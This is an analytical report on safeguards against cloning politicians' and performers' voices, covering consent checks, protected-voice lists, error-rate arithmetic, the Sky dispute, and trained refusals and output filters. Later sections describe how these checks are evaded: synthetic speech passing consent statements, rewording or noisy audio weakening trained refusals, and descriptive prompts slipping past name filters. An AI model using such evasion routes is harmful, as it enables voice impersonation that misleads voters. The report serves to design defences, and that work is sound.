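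The free-speech argument for parody is that it depends on imitation. A good impression of a president may fool some listeners for a moment, and if that were enough to make it illegal, comedians would avoid the people who most deserve ridicule. This worry is realistic, because ordinary people did mistake some of the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. Compulsory labels create a separate problem, since the government would be dictating part of what the comedian says.

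The usual reply is that a lie about who is speaking differs from a lie about politics. To punish the first, a court only has to decide whether Harris made a claim about immigration, not whether the claim is true. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in the case, compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials but conceded that AB 2839 covered much more. The district court also noted that the Supreme Court protects even deliberate falsehoods, so the state has to connect the deception to a concrete harm, not just show intent to deceive.

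Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could target false speech that actually interferes with voting, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also limit the right to sue to candidates who had suffered actual harm. The fake Biden call is close to a typical case for such a law, and a clone that confesses to taking bribes is probably defamatory already. Neither law easily covers a clone of a candidate promising an unpopular tax rise. The clip deceives voters about who is speaking, but the candidate would find it very hard to prove that it cost her votes.

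None of this requires a company to allow parody. The First Amendment restrains governments, so ElevenLabs may refuse to generate a sketch even if the amendment bars California from punishing it.

### Biometric privacy pulls the other way

A provider that checks uploads for a senator's voice has to compute a speaker embedding for every upload, including those from ordinary customers. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints and requires a company to inform people in writing and get a written release before collecting theirs. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional. The act doesn't define "voiceprint", but an embedding used to recognise a speaker is close to the word's ordinary meaning.

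A customer who clones her own voice can sign a release in a few clicks, but the check is meant to catch uploads of other people's voices, and those people aren't there to sign. If 100,000 uploads each contained a different American's voice, about 3,700 of those people would live in Illinois, based on its share of the population. If none of them had signed, the provider could owe $3.7 million even at the lower rate of $1,000 per person. A protected-voice list also requires storing an embedding of each listed person's voice, though candidates have an obvious reason to agree to that.

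EU data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, with an exception for data that the person has clearly made public. A politician's speeches are public, but that doesn't necessarily make a voiceprint computed from them public too. European regulators rejected much the same argument when they fined Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from photos on public websites.

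xAI gives no reason for excluding Illinois from voice cloning. The biometric law is still the likeliest explanation. Illinois has also protected people against unauthorised digital replicas since January 2025, but Tennessee has a comparable law and xAI serves customers there. It serves Texas as well, where a biometric law covers voiceprints but only the attorney general can sue. What sets Illinois apart is that any resident can take a company to court over a voiceprint.

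The NO FAKES bill mostly avoids this conflict. It would require platforms to find further copies of a clip by its digital fingerprint, which identifies the file rather than the speaker, so they would not need voiceprints. A cloning service cannot use that method, because each new upload is a different file. Legislators could exempt embeddings that a provider computes only to block impersonation and then deletes. The Illinois act, as passed in 2008, has no such exemption.

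## Checking that the speaker has consented

US federal law doesn't require consent verification, so each provider decides how much proof to ask for before it clones a voice. Some accept the customer's word that the speaker has consented. Others require the speaker to talk into a microphone, and a few have an employee review documents. Stricter checks stop more misuse, but they also turn away more people who only want to clone their own voices.

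### The customer's word

The simplest check is a box that the user ticks to confirm consent. In its guide to instant cloning, ElevenLabs tells users to confirm that they have the "right and consent" to make the clone before they save it. Saygili and colleagues ask for the same kind of statement and store it with the voice. Speechify used to ask for the speaker's full name and email address as well, but the customer typed these in.

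A ticked box shows that the customer has promised that the speaker consented, but not that the speaker knows about the clone. Ticking it takes an honest user about a second, and a false promise gives the provider clear grounds to close the account. Many companies have asked for little else. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

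Speechify has since stopped accepting typed names as proof of consent. According to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the change took effect for all API customers on 23 September 2026. Speechify gave them less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability. Voices that customers had already cloned still work, so a clone of a senator made with a typed name a week before the change would still work too.

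It is unclear whether ElevenLabs still relies on a checkbox for instant clones. In its general explanation of cloning, ElevenLabs says that both its instant and professional tiers include a "voice-captcha", a test in which the user reads something aloud, but its step-by-step guide to instant cloning doesn't include this step. The captcha may appear only for some accounts or uploads.

### A fixed statement

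OpenAI and Google require a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence. OpenAI's English version begins "I am the owner of this voice" and gives OpenAI permission to make a synthetic voice model from it. Google's sentence, given in *Chirp 3*, the Google Cloud guide to Instant Custom Voice, is the same apart from the company's name.

At OpenAI, the customer first uploads this statement, which fails if it departs at all from the required wording. If it passes, the customer gets an ID and submits it with a separate reference recording. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings have different speakers. The customer can use one statement for several attempts at a voice, for example when the first clone sounds poor. Google asks for a statement and a reference recording of up to 10 seconds each, made in the same surroundings, and does not let customers write their own consent script.

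Microsoft has the speaker state their first and last name and the name of the company that will use the voice. The customer also enters the speaker's name and the company's name, which must match the recording. The speaker can read the statement in Microsoft's web portal, or the customer can upload a recording of it. Read literally, the statement is weaker than OpenAI's because the speaker says only that they are "aware" of the plan to make a synthetic voice.

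A consent statement that names the company using the voice is much less useful to anyone else. OpenAI's sentence doesn't name the customer, so a recording that an actor makes for an audiobook publisher would work just as well for any other OpenAI customer. OpenAI won't accept a consent ID from another project, but someone who has the audio file could upload it again.

A recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent statement is better evidence than a ticked box, because a politician's speeches are very unlikely to contain the required sentence. The recording doesn't show when the speaker made it or whether they knew which product it was for. Most people can read the statement in a few seconds, but having to match the wording exactly is hard for someone with a stammer. Language can also be a barrier, since OpenAI has the statement in 16 languages but not in Arabic or Turkish, both of which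 Google supports.

### A fresh phrase

Providers can rule out old recordings by asking for a phrase that the speaker could not have known in advance. For their professional clones, Saygili and colleagues draw a random Turkish sentence from about three million combinations. The speaker has 15 minutes to read it aloud in a browser, and speech recognition checks the words. Speechify's new phrases work only once, work only for the customer who requested them, and expire quickly. The company therefore advises customers to request one when the speaker is ready to record.

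When ElevenLabs launched its professional tier in 2023, it gave the speaker 10 seconds to read the text, according to its *Create a Perfect Digital Copy of Your Voice*. xAI transcribes its verification phrase as the customer reads it, and says that customers can't clone someone else's voice or use an existing recording.

That describes xAI's web console but may not be true of the API. According to xAI's developer guide, enterprise customers create a voice by uploading an audio file, and the guide doesn't mention a passphrase. The company may check these customers another way, such as through their contracts. If it doesn't, its promise about existing recordings is too broad.

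Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, published a demonstration of what it calls a voice consent gate in October 2025. A language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to read aloud. In the first, the speaker agrees to the use of their voice and names the cloning model. The second is about an everyday subject, such as the weather, and adds a wider range of vowels and consonants. Hugging Face recommends recording directly from a microphone and not allowing file uploads. If the spoken words match the sentences, the system clones the voice from that recording.

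This is a neat solution because there is no separate reference recording that could belong to someone else. But the system has only a few seconds of speech to copy, and in the Turkish tests described earlier, clones made from 5 seconds of audio were noticeably less faithful than those made from 20. Hugging Face also suggests a version in which the speaker consents to the use of other recordings. That would allow a better clone, but the system would have to check whose recordings they were.

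Microsoft's code of conduct requires companies that offer voice cloning to the public through their own apps to generate a new script for each recording and block existing audio. But a business that clones an actor's voice directly with Microsoft may upload a prerecorded consent statement, presumably because Microsoft trusts a business it has approved more than an anonymous app user.

A recording of a newly generated phrase shows that someone responded to this particular request. Microsoft's *Guidance for integration and responsible use with Speaker Recognition* similarly notes that enrolling speakers with a specific text requires their active participation, while enrolling them from everyday speech does not. The main drawback for honest users is that the speaker has to be available at the right moment, so a senator can't record a statement in advance and leave her staff to finish the process.

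### Matching the statement to the reference recording

A phrase check alone would let someone read the phrase in their own voice and upload a senator's speech as the reference recording, so most of the stricter services compare the voices in the two recordings. Microsoft's *Use cases for Speaker Recognition* calls comparing a voice with one specific voice "verification" and comparing it with several voices "identification". Consent checks need only verification, which is easier.

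Microsoft may use random parts of a customer's training audio for this comparison, which makes it harder to hide another speaker among the owner's recordings. Microsoft looks for a match "with reasonable confidence" but gives no threshold or error rates.

Suppose 10,000 people try to clone their own voices, 1,000 strangers try to clone someone else's, and each person reads the phrase once. The rates below are invented for illustration, but the middle row is close to what Saygili and colleagues measured in a small test.

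| Similarity threshold | Owners rejected | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.1%, or 10 people | 4%, or 40 people |
| 0.45 | 0.5%, or 50 people | 0.5%, or 5 people |
| 0.55 | 4%, or 400 people | 0.1%, or 1 person |

Raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 rejects four more strangers but also 350 more voice owners. That is probably worthwhile for a head of state's voice but not for an ordinary one. But the provider can't tell from this check which kind of voice it has, so it can't set a stricter threshold for the people who need one.

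Extra attempts also change the odds. ElevenLabs launched its professional tier with five. If a stranger had a 0.5% chance each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting through at least once would be

$$1-(1-0.005)^5\approx 2.5\%$$

Allowing five attempts would let in 25 of the 1,000 strangers instead of 5. The real figure should be lower, because a person who sounds unlike the target on the first attempt will probably sound unlike them on the fifth. For the same reason, more attempts don't help the voice's owner much if a bad microphone is causing the rejections.

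Error rates from this kind of test may also understate how often deliberate impersonation would succeed. Saygili and colleagues compared 2,460 pairs of recordings by different speakers, none of whom was trying to sound like anyone else. In a live test, the system rejected another person's reading within three seconds, with a score of only 0.20, but a good impressionist would presumably score higher.

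ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* tells voice owners who fail verification to wait 24 hours or ask the support team to clear the failed attempts. It also advises them to match the sound and speaking style of their uploaded recordings and to read each line only once.

ElevenLabs recommends professional recording conditions for the upload, but the voice's owner then reads the verification text into a computer microphone. Because the microphone affects the verification score, an audiobook narrator with excellent studio recordings may be more likely to fail than someone who recorded everything on a laptop. Speechify gives different error codes for a misread phrase, a different speaker and an unusable recording, so an honest user knows what to fix.

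### Documents and contracts

An employee can consider evidence that software can't. According to a copy of ElevenLabs' developer documentation on Tessl, customers can request manual verification by submitting documents and, optionally, a written explanation. This could help someone whose voice has changed since the original recordings, for example through illness.

Other reviews are mainly about the customer. Microsoft's *MAI Voice 1 Model Card* describes a process in which customers must apply for access to voice cloning and be approved before they upload a consent statement and a voice sample. OpenAI also limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers. Confirming that a customer is a real publisher makes fraud less likely but doesn't prove that a particular narrator agreed.

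An identity document gives the speaker's legal name, and a signed contract can show what they agreed to, but neither proves that the voice in the recording is theirs. The reviewer still has to hear the speaker talk, perhaps on a video call, or compare the recording with one known to be theirs. The documents could also be forged.

A manual review of the speaker's consent may take days, and the speaker has to give a technology company private documents. It would be too slow and expensive for every customer, but it makes sense for public figures because there are few of them. A reviewer can also find authentic recordings of a senator in minutes and call her office on a published number.

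### What a match can't show about a public figure

A customer might submit a senator's speech and a consent statement that seems to be in her voice. If the words are correct and the similarity score is above the threshold, the check has established that the two recordings share a voice. But the software hasn't compared either recording with one known to be the senator's, so the voice could be someone else's. The check also doesn't establish that she was speaking into a microphone when the statement was submitted.

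Synthetic speech can defeat a recorded consent statement, and Hugging Face acknowledges that its gate is not foolproof for this reason. ElevenLabs says its captcha can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the person making the request, "only that the requester was present and actively participating". If the voice is synthetic, the check may not guarantee that either.

This weakness matters most for public figures. Recordings of a senator's speeches are easy to get, so a consent check that depends on voice similarity protects her less than it protects a private citizen.

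Microsoft asks speakers to state their name, but this only partly helps. Software can check that the name in the recording matches the one the customer entered, but not that it is the speaker's real name. Microsoft's code of conduct forbids customers from simulating the voices of politicians or government officials "even with their consent". By searching for the stated name, Microsoft should easily be able to turn away a senator who gives her real name, but an impostor could give a different one.

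Providers need evidence of liveness, meaning that a real person is speaking into the microphone at the time of the check. Asking the speaker to say a new phrase within a short time limit provides some evidence, and refusing uploaded files adds a little more. With Speechify's API, the customer records the speaker and sends in the file, so Speechify has less control over how the recording was made than a service that records on its own web page.

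Saygili and colleagues sensibly block their API from generating any sentence that a speaker is currently supposed to read. This stops people from using the company's own service to cheat its check, but doesn't stop them from using another service. Hugging Face suggests that future versions of its gate could check the origin of the audio or use data from the recording device. A live video call with an employee would be stronger evidence than any of these, but is practical only for a small number of voices.

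The provider also needs a way to recognize that a voice belongs to a public figure, so that it knows when to arrange the call. This requires comparing the voice with known recordings of many people, which is harder than matching two recordings.

### Agents and estates

Politicians and performers often leave business arrangements to staff or agents, but most automated checks require the speaker to take part personally. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* states that permission "relayed by someone else does not pass". An agent can negotiate the deal and set up the recording, but the performer still has to read the consent phrase.

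ElevenLabs is stricter about professional clones. According to ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*, nobody may make one of another person's voice, even with that person's consent. The speaker has to create and verify the clone on their own account and can then share it through a private link.

This is probably the best arrangement for a public figure who wants others to use her voice. The clone stays in her account, and she can presumably stop sharing it if she falls out with her campaign manager. Her protection depends on who controls the account, and is much weaker if the campaign manager set it up and knows the password.

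An estate would have to rely on documents, because a dead person can't read a consent phrase aloud. Under the NO FAKES bill, an estate could have the legal right to license a late president's voice and still fail every automated check. A careful provider would ask for proof that the estate controls the right, and for any instructions the president left about the use of his voice. A statement he recorded while alive might satisfy the software, but OpenAI's sentence doesn't mention use after death.

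xAI advertises custom voices for people who have lost their speech, but also says that customers can't clone a voice from an existing recording. The feature can therefore help someone who expects to lose their voice, but not someone who already has. A service with manual review could accept old recordings if the person also provides medical documents or confirms the request in writing during a video call.

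### Limited consent and withdrawal

A speaker who agrees to be cloned may not agree to everything the clone could be used to say. A senator might let a publisher use her cloned voice for an audiobook of her memoirs, but not for a robocall. The standard consent sentences used by OpenAI and Google mention neither a purpose nor an end date. If the NO FAKES bill became law, a customer would usually need a separate written licence anyway.

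Performers' unions have negotiated or drafted more precise terms. The US union SAG-AFTRA's agreement for personalised audio advertisements requires a performer's consent to create a voice replica and further consent to use it in any advertisement. Performers can opt out, and the producer must pay them for each new commercial and delete all copies of their voice when the employment ends. Equity New Zealand's *Voice Actor Generative AI Agreement* (2025), a template contract, restricts the sale or transfer of original recordings. It also covers false claims of the actor's endorsement and deals that would let others use the voice for AI without the actor's knowledge and consent.

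Providers enforce few such limits themselves. One exception is a trial version of Microsoft's custom voice service, meant for demonstrations. Microsoft says the speaker must record another statement before the customer can use that voice more widely. A provider could go further with a politician's voice and require her to approve each script. That would be tedious for a long audiobook but practical for a campaign that needs a few short messages a week.

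Withdrawing consent is simplest when the clone stays on the provider's servers. Deleting a voice from xAI removes both the clone and the original audio, and later requests to use it fail. At OpenAI, using a deleted or revoked voice can also produce an error. But at xAI, the customer who made the clone controls deletion, and the speaker may be someone else. A speaker in a dispute with that customer would have to ask xAI to step in.

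Google's design makes it harder for speakers to withdraw consent. Its service turns the recording into a voice cloning key, a string of text that represents the voice. According to Google Cloud, the customer stores this key, and several devices can use it at once. A speaker can't be sure that a former employer has deleted every copy. Google still generates the speech on its own servers, so it could in principle refuse a particular key, but its guide includes no procedure for speakers to request this.

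Microsoft requires companies that offer cloning in public apps to let users remove their voices at any time from the training data, the voice model and the app's features. However, Microsoft may keep a copy of a voice model for as long as it needs to for the security of its services. This is reasonable in one respect, since a copy could help investigators decide whether a fake came from a particular clone. But a speaker who withdraws consent might reasonably expect the model to be deleted, so the company should explain before the speaker records anything that Microsoft may keep a copy.

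Saygili and colleagues never store the speaker embeddings from their check, and they delete uploaded recordings seven days after training a professional clone. Even so, a senator who withdraws her consent can prevent new recordings in her cloned voice, but she may need a lawyer to stop a campaign from playing existing ones.

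## Recognising a public figure's voice in an upload

To find out whether an upload contains a senator's voice, a provider has to keep its own recordings of senators and compare every upload with all of them. The speaker doesn't have to take part, as they would in a consent check, but comparing each upload with hundreds or thousands of voices makes an accidental match more likely.

### How a protected-voice list works

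The provider collects authentic recordings of each listed person and turns them into speaker embeddings. It can average these into one embedding per person or store several, for example one from rallies and one from interviews. Storing several may not help much. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) used a list of Japanese voice actors, and the software recognised 67.5% of one set of clones whether it had one embedding per person or eight.

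When a customer uploads a reference recording, the software computes its embedding, scores it against everyone on the list and keeps the highest score. If that score is below the threshold, the customer carries on without noticing the check. If it is above, the provider can refuse to make the clone or hold it until an employee has reviewed it. With 192 numbers per voice, checking one upload against 1,000 people takes about 192,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

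When the provider adds a name to its list, it also has to check existing clones. If it lists a candidate in August, a customer may already have cloned her voice in June, so the software should compare her embedding with every stored clone.

### What ElevenLabs has disclosed

ElevenLabs updates its list of no-go voices, including when new election cycles begin, using its own monitoring, current events, user reports and outside intelligence. It blocks these voices from use, and it monitors and takes action against customers who try to generate them.

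The company mentioned "hundreds" of people in 2024 and has given no other count. It has not published their names, the similarity threshold or any error rates. It also has not said whether an employee reviews a match before the block takes effect.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. Anyone planning to fake a state legislator could use a published list to find out who isn't on it, and a published threshold would help someone distort a recording just enough to pass. Neither argument applies to error rates. ElevenLabs could publish how many uploads it blocked last year, and how many of those blocks it reversed on appeal, without helping anyone get around the list.

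### Why a long list needs a strict threshold

Suppose a list has 1,000 people on it, and an innocent upload has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any one of them. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it matches at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000}\approx 0.995\%$$

Suppose that customers upload a million recordings, 500 of which are real attempts to clone someone on the list. The software flags about 9,950 of the 999,500 innocent uploads. If it also detects 95% of the real attempts, it catches 475, so under 5% of its flags are correct. The table compares this with a stricter threshold. All the rates are invented, and the review times assume five minutes per flag.

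| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-match rate per comparison | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Innocent uploads flagged | About 9,950 | About 100 |
| Real attempts caught | 475 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.6% | 80% |
| Review time | About 870 hours | About 42 hours |

At the looser setting, automatic blocking would turn away about 21 innocent customers for every impostor, so the provider needs reviewers. A large company can staff the 870 hours of review, about half a year's work for one person. The bigger problem is keeping reviewers attentive, because someone who has just cleared 20 false alarms will expect the next flag to be another.

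At the stricter setting, the provider can block uploads automatically and let the 100 or so wrongly blocked customers appeal, but 100 real attempts get through instead of 25.

It would be better to use the looser threshold only for the people most at risk. For 20 candidates in the last weeks of a campaign, it would flag only about 200 innocent uploads in a million. Blocking everything above the stricter threshold and reviewing whatever falls between the two would instead give reviewers about 9,850 innocent uploads and 75 real attempts, or about 131 innocent uploads for each real attempt.

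Both settings are far stricter than a consent check needs. At the 0.45% false-match rate of the Turkish system described earlier, checking uploads against a list of 1,000 people would flag about 99% of innocent uploads. Rates as low as 1 in 10 million are also hard to measure. A test with 10,000 speakers gives about 50 million pairs of different people, and at that rate the provider would expect only about five false matches.

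The calculation also treats false matches as random, but they mostly aren't. A man who happens to sound like a president will probably match every time he tries to clone his own voice. If the provider counts blocked attempts against him, he will soon look like a persistent offender.

### How well listeners and software recognise public figures

Reviewers can't settle whether an upload uses a public figure's voice just by listening. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested how well people and software judge the identity of 100 public figures, all speakers of American English. The set included five people for each combination of gender, two age brackets and five accent or ethnic groups, such as Southern or Latino English. In each trial, a listener heard two clips, averaging about 12 seconds each, and answered whether they came from the same speaker. The 1,290 listeners gave 124,876 judgments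 on 9,800 pairs.

Most of the pairs included a blend of two voices. The other 1,700 used only real recordings and clones. Tang and Groh made the clones with Cartesia's Sonic 3, a commercial system.

| Pair | Share of "same speaker" answers |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one recording | 91% |
| Two recordings of one person | 69% |
| A person and their own clone | 59% |
| Two different people | 26% |
| A person and someone else's clone | 27% |

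Listeners judged a clone and its source to be different people 41% of the time. They also made this judgment about 31% of genuine pairs of recordings from one person, so cloning itself accounts for only about ten percentage points. The test is also weak evidence of how fans or constituents would perform, because most judgments concerned voices that the listener didn't recognise. In 78% of trials, the listener failed to pick out the first speaker from four names.

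Tang and Groh ran eleven speech models on the same recordings. The best four did much better than the listeners, with equal error rates of 1.5% to 1.9% on real pairs and 3.0% to 4.6% on pairs with a clone. An upload check is meant to establish who actually made the recording, so the provider should generally trust good software over an employee's judgment.

A different model, Resemblyzer, agreed best with listeners. Its error rate on real pairs was 12%, but it accounted for 61% of the variation in listeners' answers that any model could have explained. A provider that wants to predict whose voice listeners will think they hear may therefore need a different model from the one it uses on uploads.

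If reviewers at the looser threshold judged by ear alone, with the same error rates as these listeners, they would confirm about 330 of the 475 real attempts. They would also wrongly confirm about 2,600 innocent uploads, so 11% of the confirmed matches would be right. Accuracy would probably be lower in practice, because the software would have already picked out voices that sound alike. A transcript would help reviewers more. If the words in an upload also appear in a televised speech, the reviewer can find the original in a minute or two.

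The error rates for real pairs come from only 800 comparisons, far too few to show whether any model could reach an error rate as low as 1 in 100,000. At least 26 of the speakers also appear in a collection of recordings that developers used to train the better models, which may make the software look more accurate than it is. The main set of clones came from only one cloning system. The ten most active listeners gave 30% of the judgments, although leaving them out did not change how the models ranked.

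### Why performers are harder to identify

Kato's study, published in July 2026, tested voice matching on a list full of trained voices. It used about 63 hours of speech from 1,168 Japanese voice actors, cut into clips of three to four seconds. Given one clip, the software looked for the most similar other clip in the collection, and Kato counted an error if the match came from a different actor.

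A standard encoder trained on mostly English speech was wrong 13.3% of the time. Combining four encoders and applying statistical reranking to their results reduced this to 2.6% in a test with about 500 of the actors. But when the matching clip had to come from a different source recording, the same combination's error rate rose to 13.0%. This condition is closer to a provider's situation, since an upload and the stored recordings will usually come from different occasions.

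Kato also tested the software on clones of 65 freelance actors who weren't among the roughly 1,100 on the list, so every match was false. With the English-trained encoder, 46% of the clones from one cloning system and 54% from another matched somebody. An encoder trained on Japanese voice actors reduced these figures to 18% and 14%. The freelancers' real recordings produced false matches about as often as their clones, so the main cause was that the actors sounded alike.

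These rates are high partly because the threshold was loose. Kato set it where false and missed matches balance, which is much looser than a long list needs. The next table shows the effect of tightening it until the false-match rate between real recordings was about 1%. The table covers clones of 120 listed actors, all made with the Seed-VC system. A clone counts as blamed on the wrong actor if its best match was someone else and scored above the threshold.

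| Encoder and threshold | Clones recognised | Clones blamed on the wrong actor |
|---|---|---|
| English-trained, balanced | 68.2% | 19.0% |
| English-trained, stricter | 14.2% | 0.3% |
| Trained on Japanese actors, balanced | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Trained on Japanese actors, stricter | 57.1% | 0.0% |

With the English-trained encoder, a provider that avoided blaming the wrong actor would miss most of the clones. The better-matched encoder did well on both measures, so a provider should probably choose its encoder before tuning the threshold.

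A customer may upload a clone of a public figure's voice made elsewhere instead of a real recording. Kato found that synthetic speech occupies a slightly different region of the embedding space from real speech. A clone can therefore sound like its target and still score below a threshold that the provider set using real recordings.

Politicians should be easier to recognise than voice actors. Much of the difficulty in Kato's test came from the range of characters and styles that each actor performs. On a comparison set of people reading neutral sentences, the error rate after reranking was zero. Comedians who do impressions may be among the hardest people to recognise.

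The English-trained encoder also misidentified 24.5% of women's clips and 6.3% of men's. The gap disappeared with the Japanese encoder, although Kato had gender labels for only 458 of the actors. A provider that tests its list only on English-speaking men could badly overestimate how well the list protects everyone else.

Kato concludes that software like this should flag recordings for people to check, but should not trigger takedowns or penalties by itself. Refusing one upload is much milder, so automatic refusal at a strict threshold seems reasonable if the customer can appeal quickly, but automatic bans do not.

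### Who belongs on the list

Local politicians may most need to be on a list of protected voices, but such lists most often leave them out. National leaders are easy to choose because there are few of them and a fake of one can reach millions of people. But a fake of a president also attracts reporters who can debunk it within hours, while a mayoral candidate may have only one local newspaper, or none, to do that.

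Listing every public figure isn't practical. The United States has roughly half a million elected officials. Even with a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison, checking against a list that long would flag about 49,000 of every million innocent uploads. The 2026 midterms included about 500 races for Congress and state governorships, so listing the two main candidates in each would take about 1,000 entries, the size of the list in the example above. A provider could add candidates when they officially enter a race and delete the losers soon after the election to make room for the next election's candidates.

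Coverage also depends on where the company and its critics are based. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) describes a test from that year in which ElevenLabs blocked the voices of American and British politicians but not continental European ones. ElevenLabs said in early 2024 that it was working to extend the safeguard to other languages, and its help page still describes this as work in progress. The page may be out of date. If it isn't, the gap is awkward for a company that formed a partnership with Brazil's electoral court before the country's October 2026 elections.

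The same help page doesn't explain how to ask to join the list. A provider should accept requests from people with a good reason, such as a local candidate or a journalist who has already been impersonated. People who ask to be listed can also sign the written release that Illinois law requires for a voiceprint. The provider would have to confirm each applicant's identity, or someone could submit a rival's recordings under a false name and stop the rival from cloning their own voice. Even an honest listing may block other customers who sound similar.

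Deciding when to remove someone from the list of protected voices is harder than deciding when to add them. A losing council candidate can come off within weeks, but a former president stays recognisable for life, and a fake of a dead president can still mislead people. Fame is therefore a better test than office in these cases. Someone who wants to clone their own voice shouldn't have to leave the list, since the provider can make an exception for their verified account.

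### Soundalikes and the Sky dispute

A protected-voice list works best when someone uploads a real recording of a listed person. It is much less useful against a voice that only resembles theirs, as OpenAI found with Sky, a preset ChatGPT voice. Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*, complained in May 2024 that Sky sounded like her.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, and she declined. He asked again in May 2024, just before the company demonstrated a new version. On the day of the demonstration, he posted the single word "her". Johansson wrote in *Statement from Scarlett Johansson on OpenAI's use of the Sky* that ChatGPT's Sky voice was "eerily similar" to hers and that her closest friends could not tell the difference. After two letters from her lawyers, OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May.

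According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the ChatGPT voice Sky was the natural voice of an actress other than Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI had put out a casting call in May 2023, received more than 400 submissions and recorded the chosen actors that June and July, before Altman first approached Johansson. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* drew on casting documents and interviews, and found that the call was for a "warm, engaging" voice, not a clone of Johansson's.

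Voice analysis did not settle the matter. Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky, a ChatGPT voice, with the voices of about 600 actresses for NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of them, but the software often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as closer. The researchers concluded that Johansson's voice and Sky were similar but probably not identical. DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, found no match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024).

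These results are compatible. Two percent of 600 is 12, so a threshold loose enough to match Sky with Johansson might also have matched it with about a dozen other actresses. A strict threshold would have matched Sky with none of them, but Johansson's friends would still have thought it sounded like her.

Designed voices raise the same problem, even though no actor is involved. Kato generated 60 voices from written descriptions and compared them with the list of Japanese actors. The English-trained encoder matched 16.7% of them to a real actor and the Japanese one matched 11.7%, but no voice matched under both. Requiring both encoders to agree would therefore have cleared all 60, though it would probably also miss some real copies. Sixty voices from one generator are too few to base a policy on.

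The argument for Johansson's side is that a company shouldn't be able to get around a refusal by hiring someone who sounds the same. But the other actress said in a statement, quoted in Fox News' *Company behind ChatGPT disbands AI safety board*, that the backlash felt personal because "it's just my natural voice". If resemblance alone were enough to block a voice, famous people could keep lesser-known people who sound like them out of work.

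Intent is a fairer test, but a similarity score can't measure it. In Sky's case, the casting records suggest the resemblance was a coincidence, while Altman's two approaches to Scarlett Johansson and his post suggest that he at least welcomed it.

A court may soon have to weigh similar evidence. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), the former NPR host David Greene alleges that Google used his voice without permission to develop NotebookLM, which generates podcast-style conversations. Google says it used a paid actor. According to Neowin's *NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*, a forensic tool gave a confidence of 53% to 60% that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. That score means little unless we know how often the tool gives similar scores to people whose voices Google never used. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports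 that a California judge has since refused to dismiss the claims at the outset. That ruling doesn't decide whether Greene's allegations are true.

A provider can prepare for such disputes by checking each new preset voice against its protected-voice list before release. If the preset scores high for similarity to a famous person's voice, the provider can still release it, but it should keep the casting brief, the audition recordings and the actor's contract. It should also avoid asking the famous person to record the same preset.

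## Refusing requests and checking the audio a model produces

Checking a voice against a protected-voice list requires a recording, but a user can ask a conversational model for an impression without uploading one. The provider can instead train the model to decline such requests, filter prompts for names, moderate the words the model speaks, or run an output classifier on the audio. Only the classifier examines the sound itself. The one OpenAI described in 2024 checks whether the output voice differs from the approved preset voices, which is much simpler than recognizing a famous voice.

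### What each control can catch

Developers teach a model to refuse during post-training, a stage after the main training in which they show it requests with the responses they want. The model can then use the whole conversation to interpret a request. It may work out that "the man who used to host *The Apprentice*" means Donald Trump, and offer a joke about him in its ordinary voice instead of an imitation. But a model trained this way won't always refuse, and rewording the request may be enough to get around the training. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, its 2024 voice model, it saw anecdotal signs that safety training worked less well if the input audio was noisy or full of echoes, or if someone interrupted the model. A simple text-to-speech model, which only reads out a script, usually can't refuse.

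A name filter is a separate program that compares the prompt with a list of names. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same prompt. But it misses "a hoarse senator from Vermont with a Brooklyn accent", which most Americans who follow politics would recognise as Bernie Sanders. A language model could catch that description, but not "a hoarse man in his eighties with a strong Brooklyn accent", which fits thousands of men, so a provider can't refuse every such request.

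The filter also has to cover every text field a customer can fill in. For a designed voice, OpenAI accepts a description and up to 2,000 characters of sample speech, and it advises customers to repeat the description in the instructions for each conversation. An example in Google's *テキスト読み上げ生成(TTS)*, the Japanese edition of its speech-generation guide, combines a preset voice called Kore with the free-text style "cheerful and friendly". Someone could enter a president's name as the style instead. A name in the script is usually harmless, since people want to hear news about presidents read aloud.

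Script moderation checks the words for threats, sexual content and other prohibited material. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing text moderation model on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's audio output. A provider can add a rule against false voting dates that applies to any voice, but a transcript doesn't show whose voice is used.

An output classifier doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. It can check either that the audio is in a voice the provider has approved or that it isn't in a protected person's voice. The table uses the approved-voice version, and its entries are inferred from how each control works, not from tests.

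| Attempt | Trained refusal | Name filter | Script moderation | Approved-voice check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an impression of a named president | Usually catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it only if the voice drifts far from the preset |
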